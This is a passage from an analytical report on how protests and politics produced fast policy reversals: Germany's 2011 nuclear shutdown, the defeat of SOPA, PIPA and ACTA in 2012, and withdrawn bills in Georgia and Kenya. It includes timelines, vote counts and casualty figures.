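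State ministries regulate reactors on behalf of the federal government, so the orders had to come from them. Merkel met the premiers of the five states concerned on Tuesday morning. All five belonged to her party or its Bavarian sister party, and none blocked the orders. Hesse issued its orders on Friday 18 March, although its own nuclear experts had met six days earlier and concluded that Biblis needed no action.

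Ministers hardly considered passing a new law. Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, testified that even the quickest bill would have taken at least a few weeks. Merkel said nobody wanted to wait eight weeks for a decision in the mood of those days. The veto-player argument predicts this choice, since five friendly state governments are much easier to bring together in a morning than two houses of parliament.

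Germany also had a policy ready. Regulators and power companies had worked under the 2002 phase-out for eight years, whereas the extension was three months old and few people had made plans based on it. Merkel could return to rules that the whole industry knew. A government with no earlier plan could still have ordered a pause, but it would have had much more to work out before the pause ended.

### From the moratorium to the law

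On 26 March, opponents of nuclear power marched in Berlin, Hamburg, Cologne and Munich. DW's *Nuclear? No thanks* (2011) put the total at about 210,000, while The Local reported the organisers' claim of 250,000. Most of the difference comes from Berlin, where DW gave 90,000, the police more than 100,000 and the organisers 120,000. By either total, the marches together were the largest anti-nuclear protest Germany had seen.

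Baden-Württemberg voted the next day. The Greens doubled their share to 24.2% and the Social Democrats won 23.1%, according to Green Left, a left-wing Australian newspaper. Together they ousted Merkel's party, which had governed the state for almost 58 years, and formed Germany's first state government under a Green premier.

Meanwhile, two commissions were advising the federal government. The engineers of the Reactor Safety Commission reported on 16 May that German plants seemed better prepared than Fukushima for power failures and floods. They found no pattern of weaknesses linked to a reactor's age, although the ministry had chosen the seven reactors by age. An ethics commission, which the government had set up in early April, reported on 30 May that the risks of nuclear power might not have changed but that people's perception of them had, and it recommended an exit within a decade. Both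 findings appear in the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*.

The government's bill followed the ethics commission's advice. Under it, the seven reactors, and an eighth that had long been out of service, would never restart, and the other nine would close in stages by the end of 2022. The Bundestag passed the bill on 30 June by 513 votes to 79, with 8 abstentions, according to the official roll call, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011). DW's *Phaseout confirmed* (2011) reported that the Social Democrats and Greens voted with the government even though they had hoped for an earlier end date, and that only the Left party voted against.

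| What to time | Germany, 2011 | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident to announcement | 11 March, to the moratorium on 14 March | 3 days |
| Announcement to first shutdown orders | 14 March, to Hesse's orders on 18 March | 4 days |
| Announcement to vote on the law | 14 March, to the Bundestag vote on 30 June | 108 days |
| Announcement to last closure | 14 March 2011, to 15 April 2023 | 12 years |
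| Did it hold a year or more later? | Yes. Parliament let the last three reactors run a few months past the 2022 deadline during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and then they closed. | |

### Accident, election or movement?

Merkel announced the moratorium on 14 March, so the marches of 26 March cannot have caused it. They may have made it harder for the government to let the moratorium lapse in June. But environment minister Norbert Röttgen had also said on 14 March that he did not expect the suspended reactors to restart, so the government was already leaning towards permanent closure before the large marches.

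The human chain of 12 March came early enough to influence policy, but it probably had little effect of its own. It was smaller than the chain of April 2010, which had changed nothing. The organisers planned to hold it closed for only half an hour, so it disrupted very little. The government also learned little from it, because everyone had known about it for months. Butcher and Pinckney's finding about Friday protests suggests that governments discount crowds they expect, as Merkel did in her answer on ARD.

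The accident was almost certainly necessary for the reversal. In 2010, the same movement had drawn larger crowds against the same coalition and lost. Merkel told parliament on 9 June that Fukushima had changed her mind. She did not expect a tsunami in Germany, she explained in *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft* (2011), but she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she was convinced that such an accident would not happen in a technically advanced country. After it happened in Japan, she no longer trusted the probability estimates. This reasoning is coherent, and as a physicist she may well have meant it, but it is harder to reconcile with the interview of 13 March, when she already knew that a reactor building had exploded.

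The accident was not enough on its own to cause a reversal, because other governments saw the same pictures and kept their reactors. Every European Union country with nuclear plants put them through safety "stress tests", and most did nothing further. France and Britain continued with plans for new reactors. Sweden is perhaps the closest comparison, since it too had decided long before to phase out nuclear power and had loosened that decision in 2010. Its government did not change its policy after Fukushima. It had won an election the previous September and did not face another until 2014. Sweden's anti-nuclear movement was also much smaller than at its peak around 1980, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the timing of elections or the size of the movement mattered more.

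The Swiss government suspended applications for new plants on 14 March, the same day as Merkel's announcement, and decided in May not to replace the existing ones. Unlike Germany, it shut none of them immediately. Italians voted against a return to nuclear power in a referendum that June, when Italy had no working reactors to close.

There is direct evidence that the German election mattered. According to minutes of a meeting with industry leaders, leaked on 24 March, economics minister Rainer Brüderle called the moratorium "not rational" and hinted that the coming state elections were behind it. Brüderle said the minutes misquoted him. *Germany's reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (2011), published by the Polish think tank OSW within days of the moratorium, called the measures mainly a "PR trick" to calm the public before the vote. Most Germans seem to have agreed.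 A YouGov poll that month, reported by The Local, found that 70% welcomed the shutdown and 81% thought Merkel's change of course was insincere.

The Baden-Württemberg election probably explains much of the speed of the decision, and perhaps why seven reactors closed instead of one, but it does less to explain why the decision lasted. If the election had been the only motive, the government could have let the reactors restart after the defeat. Instead it wrote fixed closing dates into law, which the Greens and Social Democrats had not done in 2002. The defeat may have persuaded Merkel's party that it would keep losing votes over the issue.

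The movement's main contribution probably came in the decades before the three-day reversal. Germans had been fighting nuclear plants since the 1970s, when protesters occupied a building site at Wyhl in Baden-Württemberg. The Green party grew partly out of those campaigns, and once in government it helped to write the 2002 phase-out law. By 2011, voters alarmed by Fukushima had an anti-nuclear party to switch to and an exit plan that had already been law. Without these, an accident 9,000 kilometres away would have threatened a government in Stuttgart far less. One country's experience cannot prove this, but the explanation fits both the failure of the 2010 marches and the lack of change in most of Europe.

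### What the haste cost

The shutdown orders turned out to be illegal. RWE, which owned Biblis, sued on 1 April 2011, and Hesse's highest administrative court ruled in its favour in February 2013. The court found that the state ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing or used its discretion properly, that the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, and that the shutdown was disproportionate. The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's appeal, as World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* reported. Lawyers at the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, had warned in 2011 that the orders were probably unlawful. Biblis stayed closed despite the rulings because the new law had shut it permanently in August 2011.

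The Federal Constitutional Court (2016), in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, upheld the law that sped up the phase-out and cancelled the extra 12 years. The judges accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German plants, but held that parliament could act anyway because the use of such a risky technology depends partly on whether the public accepts the risk. The government's action under section 19(3), which was quicker than passing a law, had failed in court. A regulator using that section needed evidence of danger, whereas parliament could lawfully respond to public fear.

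The judges did find two faults in the law. Two companies could not use all of their 2002 allowances before the fixed closing dates, which put them at a disadvantage against their competitors. A different order of closures would have avoided most of this without delaying the final exit, so it looks like a mistake from drafting a complicated law in three months. The law also offered nothing to companies that had invested in their plants between December 2010 and the moratorium because of the extension.

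The Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until the end of June 2018 to correct these faults. Parliament passed an amendment, but it never took effect, and in 2020 the court ruled that parliament had still not done what the 2016 judgment required. In March 2021, ten years after a decision that had taken three days, the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in total.

The cost to the public may have been much larger. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how the system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from early deaths due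 to air pollution, which they put at about 1,100 a year in a 2019 working paper. They concluded that policymakers could justify the phase-out only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

Defenders of the phase-out reply that it helped renewable energy to grow. Between 2010 and 2019, Germany's annual output of renewable electricity rose by roughly twice as much as its nuclear output fell. But the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running, so the defence holds only if Germany would have built much less renewable power without the phase-out. That is possible, since the closures strengthened the case for building it, but it is hard to demonstrate.

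A second reply is that the European Union caps total carbon emissions from power stations, so extra emissions from German coal may have led to cuts elsewhere. That would reduce the climate harm, but not the harm to people who breathed the smoke.

Jarvis and colleagues compare the closures with reactors that stay open, which is the right test of whether closing them was wise. The harm from deciding in three days is a narrower question, because under the 2002 rules many of the same reactors would have closed within a few years anyway. Biblis A, for example, had enough of its old allowance left to run until about June 2011.

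## The defeat of online copyright measures in the United States and Europe, 2012

Protests in early 2012 stopped two attempts to tighten the policing of copyright online. The US Congress shelved a pair of bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), two days after Wikipedia and thousands of other websites temporarily shut down in protest. In Poland, Prime Minister Donald Tusk suspended ratification of an international agreement called ACTA ten days after street protests began, and the European Parliament rejected the agreement in July. In both cases the protesters created the sense of urgency themselves, without an accident like Fukushima to prompt action.

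### What the bills would have required

Both bills targeted foreign websites, beyond the reach of American courts, that supplied Americans with pirated films and music or counterfeit goods. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, introduced PIPA in May 2011, and Representative Lamar Smith, a Republican, introduced SOPA that October. Under either bill, the attorney general could get a court order against a foreign site and serve it on the American companies that helped people find or pay the site. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting* lists what each kind of company would have had to do.

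| Company | Duty under a court order |
| --- | --- |
| Internet service providers | Stop American subscribers from reaching the site, for instance by making its domain name stop working |
| Search engines | Remove links to the site |
| Payment firms | Stop payments from American customers to the site |
| Advertising networks | Stop supplying the site with advertisements |

Copyright and trademark owners could also sue, but they could serve orders only on payment firms and advertising networks. SOPA's first draft gave them a quicker route that needed no judge. A film studio could write to a payment firm accusing a site of being "dedicated to theft of U.S. property", and the firm would have five days to cut the site off unless the site's owner formally objected. The studio could also accuse a site that had deliberately avoided finding out whether its users were infringing copyright. Critics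 feared that companies like YouTube and Dropbox would have to monitor everything their users uploaded.

Network engineers argued that blocking names in the domain name system (DNS), which translates a website's name into a numerical address, would conflict with new security measures for that system. They added that anyone who knew a pirate site's numerical address could still reach it. Supporters replied that engineers could fix the conflict and that similar filters already worked against spam. They also denied that the bills amounted to censorship, since a judge would have to approve each order and the site could contest it.

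Few in Congress had reason to expect trouble over the bills, whose backers included Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved PIPA unanimously (Roll Call, *Leaders Weather SOPA Revolt*, 2012). Industry lobbies had shaped American copyright law for decades while ordinary users took little part, according to *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013).

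### Seventeen months of preparation

Benkler and colleagues traced the opposition by collecting 9,757 online stories about SOPA, PIPA and an earlier bill, published between September 2010 and January 2012. They counted the links between websites, treating each link as a sign that one writer thought another worth citing. For more than a year, the debate involved a fairly small group of technology journalists, campaigners and bloggers. Large websites joined from mid-November 2011, and millions of people took part in the week of 18 January 2012.

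A small group of campaigners did much of the work that made the blackout possible. When Leahy introduced the earlier bill in September 2010, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, published a letter of protest from 87 internet engineers. Demand Progress, a left-leaning group, collected more than 300,000 signatures and later worked with Patrick Ruffini, a consultant who ran online campaigns for the right. They turned an argument about piracy and jobs into one about internet censorship, which appealed to both left and right.

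They also had an ally in Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, who stopped the earlier bill in November 2010 and placed a hold on PIPA the following May. A hold is a notice that a senator will object if leaders try to bring up a bill without a formal vote. Without Wyden, the Senate might well have passed a bill before most internet users had heard of it.

The campaigners first tried out their tactics on a smaller scale. On 16 November 2011, which they called American Censorship Day, websites "censored" their own pages and directed visitors to their representatives in Congress. On 22 December, a user of the discussion site Reddit proposed a boycott of Go Daddy, a domain name company that supported SOPA. Go Daddy dropped its support the next day. On 10 January, Reddit announced that it would black out its site on the 18th, and more than 2,000 Wikipedia contributors helped decide whether Wikipedia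 would do the same.

Specialist sites dominated the debate throughout. The technology blog Techdirt received 337 links and the Electronic Frontier Foundation 315, compared with 78 for the *New York Times*. These counts suggest that the arguments came mainly from people who had followed the subject closely for months, although links do not measure readership.

SOPA's supporters had begun to retreat before the blackout. In December, Smith removed the five-day deadline and the route that bypassed the courts. On 13 January he said he would also remove the DNS blocking (House Judiciary Committee, *Smith to Remove DNS Blocking from SOPA*, 2012).

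### The blackout and the count

For 24 hours on 18 January, the English-language Wikipedia showed visitors a black page and a tool for looking up their members of Congress. Intellectual Property Watch's *SOPA Blackout Was Biggest Online Protest In History, Backers Say* (2012) gives the organisers' preliminary totals as 115,000 websites, 10 million petition signatures, 3 million emails and 100,000 phone calls. Google stayed online but linked from its home page to a petition that 7 million people signed, according to Ars Technica's *SOPA protest by the numbers* (2012).

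The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that 162 million people saw the blackout page. The Signpost (2012), Wikipedia's in-house newspaper, gave 162 million as the number of times the page was opened, and one person can open a page many times. More than 8 million readers looked up their representatives, but nobody knows how many of them then called. But one House aide told Roll Call that the calls were "constant", and the Senate's website could not handle everyone trying to use its contact forms.

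The news organisation ProPublica kept a running list of where members of Congress stood. Its *SOPA Opera Update* compares the start of the blackout with the following morning.

| Position on the bills | Start of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning against | No such category | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

Opposition rose by 70 while support fell by only 15, so most of the new opponents had not previously taken a public position. ProPublica found nobody who came out in favour that day. Its list relied partly on readers' reports and probably understated the damage to the bills. It still counted Senator Ben Cardin as a supporter, for example, because he remained a co-sponsor of PIPA, although he had said he would not vote for it as written.

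The Senate was less clearly lost than the combined figures suggest. Neowin's *SOPA opposition in Congress grows to 122 members* reported that ProPublica's list had 37 senators in favour of PIPA and 22 against on the evening of 19 January. Majority Leader Harry Reid needed 60 votes on 24 January to overcome Wyden's planned filibuster. If the remaining senators had divided in the same proportion, he would have had about 63. But almost everyone who had changed position that week had moved against the bills, so that split was unlikely.

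During the blackout, Reid's office said the vote would go ahead. On 20 January he postponed it, "in light of recent events", and Smith halted work on SOPA moments later. Both bills remained pending. In their statements, which Time's *SOPA Officially ‘Postponed’ Until Further Notice* (2012) printed in full, Reid hoped for a compromise within weeks and Smith promised to wait for "wider agreement on a solution". No compromise came, and both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2013.

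### What changed Congress's mind?

Technology companies had strong commercial reasons to oppose the bills, and some observers concluded that Google and Facebook had simply become effective lobbyists. Benkler and colleagues instead credit an online campaign by many groups, most of which had no traditional power in Washington. Their data are convincing evidence of where the arguments came from, but weaker evidence of what influenced Congress. Benkler and colleagues acknowledge that they could easily have missed successful lobbying, because the data exclude private emails, meetings and social networks.

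The timing suggests that public pressure mattered more than the companies' lobbying. Google, Facebook, Twitter and other companies wrote to the bills' sponsors in mid-November, but Smith's committee still started work on SOPA's amendments a month later. Members changed their positions in large numbers only when their constituents called. However, the companies gave the protest much of its audience. Google's home page reached more people in one day than any march could have, and such companies would probably oppose a campaign for limits on AI.

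On 14 January, four days before the blackout, the White House (2012) responded to two petitions, each with about 52,000 signatures, by saying it would not support legislation that reduced freedom of expression or interfered with the DNS. Wyatt (2012), in *White House Says It Opposes Parts of Two Antipiracy Bills*, judged that this all but killed the bills in their current form. The same day, Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, announced in the committee's *Issa* (2012) that Majority Leader Eric Cantor had promised no House vote without a consensus.

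Neither statement settled the matter. The White House had also asked for an anti-piracy law that year, and its press secretary stressed this on 17 January. That day Smith said his committee would return to SOPA in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SOPA anti-piracy bill markup to resume next month, lawmaker says* (2012). On 18 January Smith disputed Issa's account of Cantor's promise.

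SOPA was therefore probably stuck in the House before the Wikipedia blackout. In the Senate, some members of the Judiciary Committee had already asked for more time, but Reid still planned to hold the vote on PIPA. He called it off within two days of the blackout, and no other event that week explains the change as well. Without the blackout, the Senate would most likely have voted on a weakened PIPA, which might have passed.

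Splits within the parties made it easier to retreat. Issa opposed Smith, a fellow Republican, and Wyden opposed Leahy, a fellow Democrat, so members could change sides without helping the other party. The calls probably also mattered as new information about what voters wanted, since few members had ever heard from voters about copyright. Four in five members had not declared a position, so they had no earlier promise to break.

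Benkler and colleagues doubt that the success would be easy to repeat. The subject intensely interested people with technical skills, and the campaigners only had to block a specific bill in a system that offers many chances to do so.

### ACTA, from Kraków to Strasbourg

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, or ACTA, was part of the same drive for stronger enforcement. Benkler and colleagues explain that American trade negotiators used such agreements to export US copyright rules and to make those rules hard for Congress to undo. Eleven parties, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, negotiated ACTA between 2008 and 2010. Eight signed it in October 2011, and the EU and 22 of its 27 member states signed on 26 January 2012.

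ACTA dealt with customs checks, damages and criminal penalties for copying on a commercial scale. It also allowed governments to make internet providers identify subscribers accused of infringement. The negotiators worked largely in secret, and leaked drafts raised the possibility of disconnecting repeat offenders. The final text contained no such rule, but the secrecy had made many people distrust official assurances.

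News that Poland was about to sign ACTA broke on 19 January, the day after the American blackout. Hackers brought down government websites, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk said he would not yield to blackmail. Street protests began in Warsaw on 24 January, and the next day about 15,000 people marched in Kraków. Poland still signed on 26 January. On 3 February Tusk suspended ratification, saying that his government had not consulted widely enough. Two weeks later he said he had been wrong about ACTA and urged other European leaders to reject it.

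Tusk faced no election like the one in Baden-Württemberg, since his party had won a national election three months earlier and the next was more than three years away. But he lost little by conceding. His ministers had defended ACTA by saying it would require no changes to Polish law, which also meant that Poland could do without it. Many of the marchers were young, and young voters had helped bring Tusk's party to power in 2007, so he could not dismiss the crowds as his usual opponents.

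The Czech and Latvian governments soon suspended ratification too, and Germany postponed signing on 10 February. The next day, tens of thousands of people marched in cities across Europe, including about 16,000 in Munich. The marches came too late to cause any of those decisions, although governments knew they were coming. The marches probably had more influence on the European Parliament, whose consent the EU needed before it could join the treaty.

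A narrow majority of the European Parliament had welcomed ACTA in November 2010. By the time members voted on the agreement on 4 July 2012, 2.8 million people had signed a petition against it. The Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Many of those who abstained were on the centre-right and had wanted to wait for the EU's highest court to rule on whether it was lawful.

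Protest was not the only reason for this collapse in support. The Parliament had gained its veto over trade agreements only in December 2009, and its members had complained about the secrecy of the talks since early 2010. Rejecting ACTA was a chance to show that governments could no longer ignore the Parliament. But members had the same grievance in November 2010, when a majority supported the agreement, so the protests probably explain most of the change.

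### Easier to stop than to make

| What to time | SOPA and PIPA | ACTA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass protest to announcement | 18 January 2012, to the postponement on 20 January: 2 days | 24 January 2012, to Tusk's suspension on 3 February: 10 days |
| Announcement to binding act | None. The bills expired in January 2013. | 3 February, to the European Parliament's vote on 4 July: 152 days |
| Did it hold a year or more later? | Yes, for site blocking. Congress later passed other parts of SOPA. | Yes. ACTA never entered into force. |

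An international agreement is easiest to stop at ratification. By then the text is public and fixed, so opponents have a specific document to oppose, and each country's approval depends on politicians whom its citizens can pressure. ACTA included criminal penalties, so it needed approval from individual member states as well as from the European Parliament, and a refusal by Poland could have held it up for the whole EU.

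The effect reached well beyond Europe. ACTA needed only six ratifications to enter into force, so the other signatories could have gone ahead without the EU, but only Japan ratified it. A global standard was much less useful without one of the world's largest markets, and the protests had shown other governments that ratification might hurt them politically.

The same structure works against a movement that wants an agreement. In an invented example, a treaty needs approval from ten parliaments, each with an independent 90% chance of approving it. The chance that all ten approve is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Protesters can reduce this to zero by persuading one parliament to refuse, but making one parliament certain to approve raises it only to 0.9⁹, or about 39%. To raise it above 50%, they would have to make four parliaments certain to approve.

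ACTA's opponents also did not need to agree on a replacement. Some objected to the secrecy, some to the treatment of internet users and others to copyright itself, but they could all demand rejection. Supporters of a new treaty have to agree on its terms. ACTA's negotiators took more than two years to settle its text, with no mass movement to hurry or obstruct them. The episode therefore shows how quickly protest can stop an agreement, but not that protest could produce one as quickly.

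### What came back

Congress did not pass a site-blocking law in the following decade, but it adopted several less prominent parts of SOPA. Within a year it had raised the penalties for trafficking in counterfeit drugs and the fines for economic espionage. In December 2020 it made running a commercial pirate streaming service a felony, a narrower version of SOPA's rule on streaming. The campaign against SOPA had focused on blocking and censorship, and these measures drew no comparable protest. In January 2025, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a leading opponent of SOPA, introduced a bill that would let courts order the blocking of foreign piracy sites.

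ACTA's defeat did not stop site blocking in Europe either, because a 2001 EU directive already allowed courts to order it. In 2019 the EU went further than ACTA with a directive that made large platforms liable for copyrighted material users uploaded, unless the platforms made their best efforts to keep it out. Opponents tried the methods of 2012 again. The German-language Wikipedia shut down for a day, about 5 million people signed a petition, and tens of thousands marched on 23 March.

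Three days later, the European Parliament passed the directive by 348 votes to 274. A motion to allow votes on amendments, including one that would have deleted the rule on platforms, failed by five votes. This time musicians, authors and publishers had campaigned hard for the directive, and the Parliament's negotiators had helped to write the final text. Poland, by then under a different governing party, asked the EU's highest court to annul the central part of the rule, and lost in April 2022.

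## Withdrawn bills that returned: Georgia in 2023 and Kenya in 2024

Georgia's ruling party dropped a bill after two nights of protest in March 2023 and brought it back thirteen months later. That was a much shorter gap than the seven years between the defeat of ACTA and Europe's next big fight over copyright. In Kenya, President William Ruto refused to sign a tax bill in June 2024, eight days after mass protests against it began, and some of its measures became law that December. Both governments gave up a bill within days but kept pursuing its aims. The human toll was much higher in Kenya, where police killed dozens of protesters.

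### Georgia's foreign-agents bill

A group of MPs called People's Power, who had left the ruling Georgian Dream party but still voted with it, introduced the bill in February 2023. It would have required non-governmental organisations and media outlets that got more than 20% of their funding from abroad to register as "agents of foreign influence" or pay stiff fines, according to OCCRP's *Georgia's Ruling Party Vows to Kill Foreign Agent Bill after Mass Protests* (2023). Most Georgian NGOs, including those that monitor elections, depend on foreign grants. Opponents called it the "Russian law", after a 2012 act that the Russian government had used to suppress its critics.

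Supporters compared the bill to America's Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, rejected that comparison in its *Urgent Opinion on the Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence* (2024), which examined the 2024 version. The Commission explained that the American act covers people who work under a foreign principal's direction and control, and that only about 5% of registrants are non-profit organisations. The Georgian law presumes that anyone who takes enough foreign money serves the donor, and it allows no evidence to the contrary. A Tbilisi charity with an income of 100,000 lari would have to register if 21,000 of it came from a Swedish foundation, even if the foundation had never told it what to do.

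### Two nights in Tbilisi

Georgia's parliament passed the foreign agents bill at first reading on Tuesday 7 March 2023, sooner than most people had expected. DW reported that tens of thousands gathered outside the building. Police used tear gas and water cannon, and detained 133 people over two days, according to Interfax's *Georgia's ruling party withdraws foreign agents bill amid protests*.

On 8 March the speaker of parliament asked the Venice Commission for its opinion, which might have given the government more time. The crowds returned that night, and the next morning Georgian Dream announced that it would withdraw the bill "unconditionally". Opposition leaders called another protest for that evening, as Light (2023) reported in *Georgian ruling party withdraws 'foreign agents' bill but faces more protests*. They had a practical reason, since a bill that had passed its first reading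 remained under consideration until parliament voted it down. Parliament did so on 10 March by 35 votes to 1, with most of the ruling party not voting, and the protests ended.

Georgian Dream said it was withdrawing the bill "unconditionally", but it made little effort to hide that it had changed its mind only about the timing. In its withdrawal statement, quoted in 1TV's *Parliamentary majority withdraws Foreign Agents Bill* (2023), the party blamed a "machine of lies" for misleading part of the public. It said it would wait for the "emotional response" to subside and then hold meetings to tell people the truth about the bill, according to Mchedlidze (2023), in *Georgian Dream Withdraws 'Foreign Agents' Bill Due to High Public Pressure*. International IDEA's *Georgia* (2023) records that party officials spent the rest of the month defending the bill and promising to reintroduce it in some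 form.

### The bill comes back

On 3 April 2024, Georgian Dream announced that it would reintroduce the bill with the same content, except that organisations would now register under a new label, "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Parliament passed the bill in three readings, on 17 April, 1 May and 14 May. The government consulted nobody outside parliament, and MPs made substantive changes at the last stage that they did not immediately publish.

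The protests were larger than in 2023 and lasted for weeks instead of two nights. News agencies estimated that at least 50,000 people marched through Tbilisi on 11 May. President Salome Zourabichvili, who had broken with the ruling party, vetoed the law on 18 May. Three days later the Venice Commission recommended repealing it. On 28 May parliament overrode the veto with 84 votes.

The override was quick because a Georgian president has only a weak veto. Parliament can override it with 76 of its 150 votes, so a party that can pass a controversial law can nearly always override the president too. Zourabichvili therefore could not really block the law, and her opposition delayed it by only ten days.

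### What had changed in thirteen months

Georgian Dream expected protest the second time. In 2023 it had apparently thought the bill would pass without much trouble, so the first night's crowd surprised it. By April 2024 it knew how much protest the bill could provoke, and it had seen the crowds go home once the immediate danger passed. It would have learned little from another crowd of the same size. But the 2024 crowds were bigger, so lack of surprise cannot be the whole reason the party did not back down again. It also had more to lose from a second retreat, which would have shown its opponents that they could stop any law with large street protests.

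The party had also prepared. On 29 April it bused supporters from around the country to its own rally in Tbilisi, where its billionaire founder, Bidzina Ivanishvili, told them that a "global war party" was directing the opposition from abroad. The next night police used force against the bill's opponents, and Georgia's public defender called for an investigation. In mid-May the president of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly condemned attacks on activists, journalists and opposition politicians.

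The election calendar mattered too. In March 2023 the next parliamentary election was nineteen months away, so Georgian Dream could drop the bill and still have time to pass it before the vote. By April 2024 the election was less than seven months away. The organisations that would have to register included groups that planned to monitor the count and media that reported on the government. The election probably gave the party a reason to press on, because the law weakened some of the people who could challenge the result. Merkel had a reason to yield before an election in 2011 because she feared losing votes.

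By 2024 the European Union had also lost its best means of pressure. In June 2022 it had made Ukraine and Moldova candidates for membership but told Georgia to wait, so in March 2023 the bill could easily have spoiled Georgia's chance of becoming a candidate. The EU granted candidate status that December. European officials objected at least as strongly in 2024 as they had the year before. On 16 April they warned that the law could compromise Georgia's path to membership, on 25 April the European Parliament condemned it, and on 15 May the EU's foreign policy chief urged Georgia to withdraw it. But membership was years away and required reforms that would have made it easier for Georgian Dream to lose power.

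The loss of EU leverage and the approaching election seem the most convincing explanations, since they explain why the party was willing to face even bigger crowds. But all four factors changed together, and nobody outside the party's leadership knows how it weighed them.

Georgian Dream won the October 2024 election by the official count, which the opposition rejected. In November the government announced it would not pursue EU membership talks until the end of 2028. Protesters gathered in Tbilisi every night for more than a year, but the government did not reverse the decision. In 2025 parliament added a harsher registration law, with prison sentences, and required government approval for foreign grants. The Venice Commission found the new registration law so broad that the authorities could apply it indiscriminately, according to InterPressNews' *Venice Commission publishes opinion on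 the "Foreign Agents Registration" law*.

### Kenya's Finance Bill

Every year Kenya's parliament passes a finance bill that sets taxes for the financial year starting on 1 July. The 2024 bill was meant to raise about 346 billion shillings ($2.7 billion). It included 16% value added tax on bread, an annual tax on cars of 2.5% of their value, a new duty on cooking oil and an "eco levy" on goods that included nappies and sanitary towels.

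The government needed the money mainly because of its debts. Kenya owed more than 10 trillion shillings, roughly $80 billion, and interest alone took over a third of government revenue. A lending programme with the International Monetary Fund required it to collect more tax. Ruto could choose which taxes to raise, but without more revenue he would have to cut services or borrow more, which would add to the interest.

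### Eight days in June

Young Kenyans organised the protests on social media, without a party or a recognised leader. On 18 June, the first day of mass protest in Nairobi, the ruling coalition dropped the taxes on bread, cars and cooking oil. This partial concession did not satisfy the protesters, which fits Leuschner and Hellmeier's finding that more protest tends to follow a concession. On 20 June people marched in 19 of Kenya's 47 counties, and one protester died of a gunshot wound, according to Mule's *Statement on the Aftermath of Protests against the Finance Bill 2024*.

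Kenya's parliament passed the amended bill on 25 June by 195 votes to 106. Thousands of people broke into the parliament grounds that afternoon, and some set fire to part of the building. Police shot dead six protesters outside the building, according to Amnesty Kenya's *Background to the 25 June Extended Press Release* (2024). That evening Ruto called the events treasonous and sent in the army to support the police.

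The next day President Ruto said, "I concede", and refused to sign the bill. He returned it to parliament and asked it to delete every clause. Parliament could have overridden him only with a two-thirds majority, and his own coalition was not going to try, so his refusal was enough to stop the bill on the day he changed his mind.

The 2024 protests may have worked partly because they had no opposition leader like Raila Odinga and drew people in Ruto's own strongholds as well. The national human rights commission's list of the first 39 dead includes four people in Uasin Gishu and one in Nandi, counties that had voted heavily for Ruto. In 2023, he had signed a finance act that doubled the tax on fuel. Odinga, whom he had beaten in the 2022 election, led months of protests over the cost of living, with crowds largely from areas that had voted against Ruto. Dozens of people died, but Ruto kept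 the taxes.

This is good evidence for the signalling account, but the protests also differed in how disruptive they were. Protesters set fire to parliament in 2024 but not in 2023, and a president who has just lost control of the building for an afternoon may concede no matter who the protesters are. Some protesters soon demanded that Ruto resign. He stayed in office, unlike Nepal's prime minister in the youth uprising of 2025.

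### The dead and the missing

When Ruto announced his decision on 26 June, he said that six people had died. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, a state body independent of the government, had already recorded that police had killed 22 people, according to Transparency International Kenya's *Kenya's tax protests* (2024). Days later the police still counted only 19 deaths, and Ruto accused the commission of spreading unverified figures, according to Nation's *Kenyan youth stage #OccupyEverywhere protests* (2024).

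The commission's totals kept rising for months. The figures below come from Mule's *Update on the Status of Human Rights in Kenya* (2024), Mutura's *KNCHR report* (2024) and Mule's *Statement on the Recent Surge of Abductions/Enforced Disappearances in Kenya* (2024).

| Date of the count | Killed in the protests | Abducted or disappeared since June | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 July 2024 | 39 | 32 | Not given |
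| November 2024 | 60 | 74 | 26 |
| 26 December 2024 | No new figure | 82 | 29 |

By November the commission had also recorded 610 injuries and 1,376 arbitrary arrests. It described the abductors as unidentified armed people and their victims as outspoken critics, particularly on social media. The head of police denied that officers were responsible. The commission replied that abductors were taking people in broad daylight, sometimes on camera, and that the police had arrested nobody.

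Most of the abductions took place after Ruto had given in. Klein and Regan treat concession and repression as alternatives, but Kenya's authorities conceded on the tax and kept arresting the people who had opposed it. If the commission is right about who the victims were, someone was also targeting the movement's best-known voices. A count of concessions would record 26 June as a success for protest and leave out the arrests and abductions.

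### What came back, and what did not

On 11 July Ruto dismissed almost his entire cabinet. Within two weeks he had reappointed many of the ministers and given four posts, including the finance ministry, to senior figures from Odinga's party. Few protesters had asked for this apparent concession, and it left parliament with hardly any opposition.

Ruto proposed to cover the 346 billion shilling gap by cutting spending by 177 billion and borrowing the remaining 169 billion, about half the total. The rating agency Moody's downgraded Kenya in July.

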